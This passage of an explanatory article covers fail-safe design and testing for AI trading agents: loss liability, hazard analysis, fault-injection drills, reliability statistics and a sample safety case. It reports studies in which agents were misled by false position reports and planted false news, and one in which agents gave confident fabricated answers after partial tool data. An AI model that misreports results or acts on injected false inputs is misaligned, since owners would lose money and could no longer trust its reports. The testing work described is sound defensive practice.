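Investor insurance doesn't fill this gap. When an American broker fails and assets are missing, the Securities Investor Protection Corporation covers up to $500,000 per customer, including up to $250,000 for cash. It doesn't cover losses from bad trades at a solvent broker.

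A contract with a retail customer doesn't release a broker from Rule 15c3-5. A broker that breaks the rule faces a penalty from the SEC, but the customer doesn't automatically get a refund.

The case for leaving losses with customers is that they choose the agent, write its instructions and keep its profits. If a broker refunded every loss blamed on an agent, a customer could have one agent bet $1,000 on a rise and another bet $1,000 on a fall, then keep the profit and claim a refund for the loss. But customers can't inspect the language model, usually can't react in time, and can't set a limit that the product doesn't offer.

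Brokers are in a better position to prevent many of these losses because every order passes through their systems, and one well-designed cap can protect thousands of accounts. SEBI's framework already makes brokers answerable for the vendors of trading algorithms by treating the broker as the principal and the vendor as its legal agent. Brokers can object that they can't tell a mistake from a bold decision because they don't see what a customer told an outside agent to do. This objection doesn't apply to every case, since Finder reports that Robinhood's support staff can compare the customer's instruction with what the agent did. A more serious concern is that brokers who had to pay for all such mistakes might ban outside agents or charge heavily for them.

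Developers know the most about how an agent was built and tested, and they can correct a fault for every user at once. Liability would give them a reason to test what happens after a crash. But it is often unclear who the developer is. One company may supply the model, volunteers may write the framework, and the owner may connect the two. The maker of a general-purpose model may not know someone is using it to trade. For professional trading, RTS 6 avoids this problem by making the trading firm responsible for its software, whoever wrote it.

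The same question arises in payments, where Breeden named liability for agents' erroneous or fraudulent transactions as one of the main issues for regulators. Britain's finance ministry plans to consult on how payment rules should adapt.

A sensible division would assign each loss to whoever could most easily have prevented it. Suppose a customer sets a cap of $500 per trade, but a $5,000 order goes through and loses $1,000. The broker should pay, because its cap failed. It should also pay if it promised to cancel an order on disconnection and the order executes anyway. If the agent loses $1,000 on a series of valid $500 trades, the customer should bear the loss, unless the developer advertised a loss limit that didn't work. This division is fair only if customers can set a cap, and Finder lists a cap on trade size for just one of the five companies.

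## How can a fail-safe design be tested before it is needed?

A stop mechanism may go unused for months, and its first real use will probably come at a bad moment. Before then, its owner can list what could go wrong, cause those faults on purpose, and check what happens to the account.

### Hazard analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an engineer lists how each component can fail, what would happen as a result, and how the failure would be detected. For instance, a price feed can freeze, causing the agent to trade on an old price, and a timestamp check should catch this. Engineers often score severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. This can rank a minor failure above a ruinous one. A rare failure that bankrupts the firm might score 10 × 1 × 3 = 30, while a weekly nuisance scores 2 × 8 × 3 = 48.

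FMEA can also miss accidents in which no part breaks. Thomas's *STPA Introduction* (2024) gives the example of a spacecraft computer that works as designed but disables a thruster in mid-air because it wrongly registers that the craft has landed. Lobstar Wilde's transfer was similar, since the wallet and the framework carried out the model's instructions exactly. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is meant to find such cases too. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* says it covers unsafe interactions between components as well as component failures.

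An earlier edition of the slides, Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, divides the method into four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could cause them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who commands what and what feedback comes back.
3. Find the unsafe control actions, the commands that would create a hazard in some situation.
4. Work out how each one could come about.

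In the third step, the analyst considers what happens if a controller fails to give a command, gives it in the wrong situation, gives it at the wrong time, or stops or continues it wrongly. For an order gateway and the command "cancel all orders", the result might be:

| Problem | Unsafe control action | Effect on the account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not given | The gateway doesn't cancel when the agent has crashed with purchases open | Purchases execute unwatched as the price falls |
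| Given | The gateway cancels when one order is a stop-loss or the unfilled half of a pair | A position loses its protection |
| Too early | The gateway cancels while a new order is still on its way to the broker | The new order arrives afterwards and stays open |
| Too late | The gateway cancels after the price has reached the purchase orders | The account holds shares that nobody is managing |
| Stopped too soon | The gateway gives up when the broker rejects one cancellation | The remaining orders stay open |
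| Continued too long | The gateway goes on cancelling after the backup has begun to sell | The backup can't reduce the position |

Each row leads to a rule and a test. For example, to handle an early cancellation, the gateway should block new orders before it cancels open orders, then check again later. The fourth step supplies the faults to test with. The gateway might fail to cancel because its list of open orders is out of date, so a tester can give it an old list.

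### Faults to inject

Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault to see how a system responds. A tester can place a small program between the gateway and the broker's test system to delay, drop, repeat or change messages.

| Fault | How to cause it | Pass condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen price | Repeat a $50 price with fresh arrival times while the true price falls to $45 | The position is no larger than when the price froze |
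| Delayed confirmation | Execute a purchase of 100 shares and hold back the reply for a minute | The account holds 100 shares, not 200 |
| Duplicate message | Report the same purchase of 100 shares twice | The account never sells more than 100 shares |
| Connection lost halfway through a trade | Cut the connection after the agent buys oil company A and before it shorts B | Within five minutes, the account holds both positions or neither |
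| Unavailable model | Return an error to every request for six hours | The chance of losing more than $1,000 before someone can respond stays at or below 1% |

Every pass condition should describe the state of the account. Checking that "the agent restarts within 30 seconds" is easier, but it would miss a failure like that of Lobstar Wilde, an agent that restarted without trouble and then gave away its holdings. The tester should read the result from the broker's records, because the agent's own log may contain the error.

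How a test measures success can change which design looks best. *FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026) tested payment agents with late, duplicate and missing messages, and graded them on the merchant's final financial position. A simple rule that ships goods at the first sign of payment chose correctly in 65.7% of runs, the second-best result among the ordinary rules. But on pairs of cases that looked identical at first and ended differently, it lost the most money, about $254 per case, compared with $104 for a rule that waited for authoritative confirmation.

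A tester should also repeat each drill with different delays, because timing can change the result. Another rule was right in 54% of single runs but got only 17% of the tasks right in all five, because its success depended on which messages happened to arrive.

### False positions and false news

The most dramatic result for trading agents comes from false reports of their own holdings. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) replayed a month of prices for about 100 large American stocks to agents that started with $5,000. One agent followed fixed steps, and the other chose its own tools.

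In one test, the fixed-step agent kept receiving reports that it still held shares it had already sold. It went on selling, built up a large short position in a rising market, and lost 61%. Without the false reports, it gained 0.9%.

The other agent kept receiving reports that it held none of a stock, so it kept buying it. Its return rose from 7.8% to 9.8% because the stock's price went up. A test that measured only profit would have passed this agent, even though its largest position had grown from 39% to 63% of its capital. An exposure limit that reads positions from the broker would address both failures. These percentages are weak evidence about other months, and the replay had no trading costs.

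False news is hard to filter out by adding more agents. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) tested false-news attacks over roughly 10,000 trading decisions. The attacks succeeded 74% of the time when agents debated as equals, but 9% of the time when they were arranged in a star with one agent at the centre.

### Can agents recover from interrupted actions?

Most recovery studies use business software, but a lost reply causes the same difficulty there as at a broker. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 12 tasks, including a wire transfer and a subscription renewal. The agents attempted each task both normally and with a fault in which the service completed the action but its reply never arrived. In 5,760 runs, two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the normal tasks, but recovered from the fault in only 46.7% of the cases they could normally complete. When they simply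 retried, they duplicated an action in 53.3% of trials.

A newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, didn't solve this. It completed 81% of normal tasks but recovered only 21% of the time with simple retries. Unique request numbers helped only where the service recognised them. When Sah and colleagues made all 12 services recognise them, recovery for Gemini and another commercial model, GLM-5.2, rose from 33% to 97%, with no duplicates. An owner should therefore test whether the broker rejects a repeated order number.

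Half-finished changes were much harder to recover from. On four tasks that the fault interrupted midway, neither retries nor request numbers led to a recovery. Checking the service's state before retrying worked 26% of the time. The half-finished oil trade is this type of problem, so repairing it needs a rule written for that trade.

An agent that prevents duplicate actions may still not know whether an action completed. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, injected ten types of fault into a system that executed stored model responses. With all protections on, none of 200 crashed or repeated requests took effect twice, compared with 117 of 200 in simpler versions. But without a step that checked the target system's records, all 100 actions that had completed just before a crash remained unresolved. The full protections cut throughput to about a seventh of the simplest version's, which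 would matter little to an agent that trades every few minutes. The study is a single-author preprint, and its target was a small test database.

A tool that returns partial data can be more dangerous than one that returns an error. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested four models on 30 tasks, in 2,100 runs with tool faults. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38% of runs ended with a confident wrong answer. When a tool refused access, 15% did, and most of the rest ended with an honest report of failure. A drill should therefore include partial data, such as a position list with half its rows missing. In the same study, a monitor that checked answers against the tool outputs, mostly with ordinary code, reduced wrong answers across all faults from 17.3% to 10.8%.

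Written advice is a less dependable remedy. In the main comparison in *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026), recovery advice changed success rates by between −8.3 and +1.1 percentage points relative to a neutral reminder. A revised version of the advice later helped, mainly with a weaker model.

Rolling an agent back to an earlier state also has limits. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that a settled financial transaction can't be undone, even though an agent's beliefs can always return to an earlier version. Restoring a saved copy can erase other people's work. In file tests reported in *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), it removed the agent's edit along with changes someone else had made after the copy was saved. A gateway that restores yesterday's record of an account must therefore add back every trade made since.

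### What a replay of a past crisis leaves out

A backtest runs a strategy on past prices, which don't react to the agent's orders. If a backup sells the firm's $10 million of stock in a replay of March 2020, the recorded price stays the same. The sale would cost about $134,000 even in an ordinary market, according to the square-root rule. A replay also can't show what happens when thousands of accounts use the same model, because those accounts didn't exist then. Price records don't contain lost connections or missing replies, so the tester has to add them.

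A language model's training data may also include the crisis being replayed. Gemini handled a famous hoax much better in its original wording than after Wang and Saxena removed a name from it. A tester can change names, dates and price levels, but a one-day fall of 22.6% may still identify October 1987. Events after the model's training data ends are a fairer test, but they rarely include a crisis. If the backup controller is ordinary code, it has no training data, so replays are more informative about the backup than about the agent.

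### What 300 clean drills prove

Suppose a backup passes n independent drills without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence makes that chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a fail-safe passes 300 drills without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 drills without a failure. A single failure in 300 drills raises the limit to about 1.6%, and getting back to 1% takes about 470 drills in total, with no second failure.

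Whether a 1% failure rate is acceptable depends on how often the backup is needed and how many accounts rely on it. If an agent needs its backup 12 times a year, the backup fails about once in eight years. A broker with 1,000 such accounts would have about 120 failures a year.

The drills also have to be independent, and repeats of one scenario are not. Suppose the 300 drills are 30 scenarios run ten times each, and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5. They are then worth only

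300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 55

independent drills, and the limit rises to about 5%. Sharma's 14,445 graded runs similarly came from only 276 independent units. No number of drills covers a scenario that nobody thought to include.

### Butler and Finelli's argument

Aircraft designers often aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing this through testing would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need 342 years. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing can't establish reliability at this level.

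If two separately written programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail independently, both fail together only once in 10 billion hours. But Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such low rates. A tester would have to observe joint failures that almost never happen, which takes as long as testing for the low rate directly.

A trading agent needs less reliability than an airliner, but the argument still applies. To show that a ruinous failure happens on at most one trading day in 10,000, an owner would need about 30,000 trading days without one, or 119 years. The owner would have to restart the count whenever the provider changed the model.

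The usual reply is that only the backup has to be that reliable, and a backup can be small. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) estimates that a modest 32-core computer could, within a day, test every possible input to a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no values. That is about 134 million combinations. A gateway check on price, position and order size, each stored as a 16-bit number, has 281 trillion combinations, which would take about 5,700 years to test at the same speed.

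Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets its specification for every input. Slagel, White and colleagues did this in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance* for a simple braking system with an unverified controller, and learned from the proof how often the monitor has to check. Johnson and Butler warn in *Design for Validation* that such proofs are practical only if engineers design the system for them. A trading backup would therefore need few inputs, fixed rules and no language model.

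A probably faultless backup also makes the risk easier to calculate. Suppose the agent needs rescuing on 1% of days, and the developer is 95% confident that the backup has no faults. Even if a faulty backup always failed, the chance that the agent needs rescuing and the backup fails would be at most 1% × 5% = 0.05% a day. The developer doesn't have to measure how often the two fail together. But the 95% is a judgement, and one misunderstanding about the market could affect both programs. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) point out in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* that reviewers of critical software don't expect to find faults at that stage, so it is hard to say how much confidence a clean review should add.

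A proof that a system meets its specification can't show that the specification is right. Two teams wrote software for the Qantas 72 aircraft from the same specification, and neither version prevented the dive. A backup's specification has to assume that the broker will carry out a cancellation and that someone will buy the shares. Only real-world tests can check such assumptions.

### A safety case for one agent

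A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. It breaks a top claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one, so a reader can see which part of the argument is weakest.

Take the firm's agent that trades one large American stock at about $50. It has no loan, holds at most 8,000 shares during the day and fewer than 2,000 overnight, and uses a fixed version of its model. The top claim could be that, on any trading day in the next six months, the chance of losing more than $5,000 through a failure is at most 0.1%. It depends on at least six others:

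| Claim | Main evidence | Can current evidence carry it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent can't send an order beyond the gateway's limits | Formal proof of the checks, and a test that the agent has no other access | Yes |
| No order that adds risk stays open for more than a minute after a crash | Drills with the broker | Yes, down to a failure rate of about 1% after 300 independent drills |
| The gateway's record is correct after a restart | Fault injection | Yes, if the broker recognises repeated orders and reports their status |
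| The monitor notices bad inputs and a failing strategy | Past data and invented cases | Partly: simple checks catch many broken feeds, but not false news or many changes in the market |
| The backup can sell the shares within the loss limit | Estimates of market impact | Only in ordinary markets |
| Someone responds before the account stops being safe | Unannounced practice alerts | Only for the people and hours tested |

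The evidence doesn't support the top claim, because the claims about detection and selling are too weak for a limit of 0.1%. More drills of the cancel function wouldn't change this. The firm could instead give the agent a separate account that holds $5,000 in cash and can't borrow or sell short, which limits the loss even if the monitor and the backup both fail. The case would then depend almost entirely on the broker enforcing those restrictions, which the firm can test directly.
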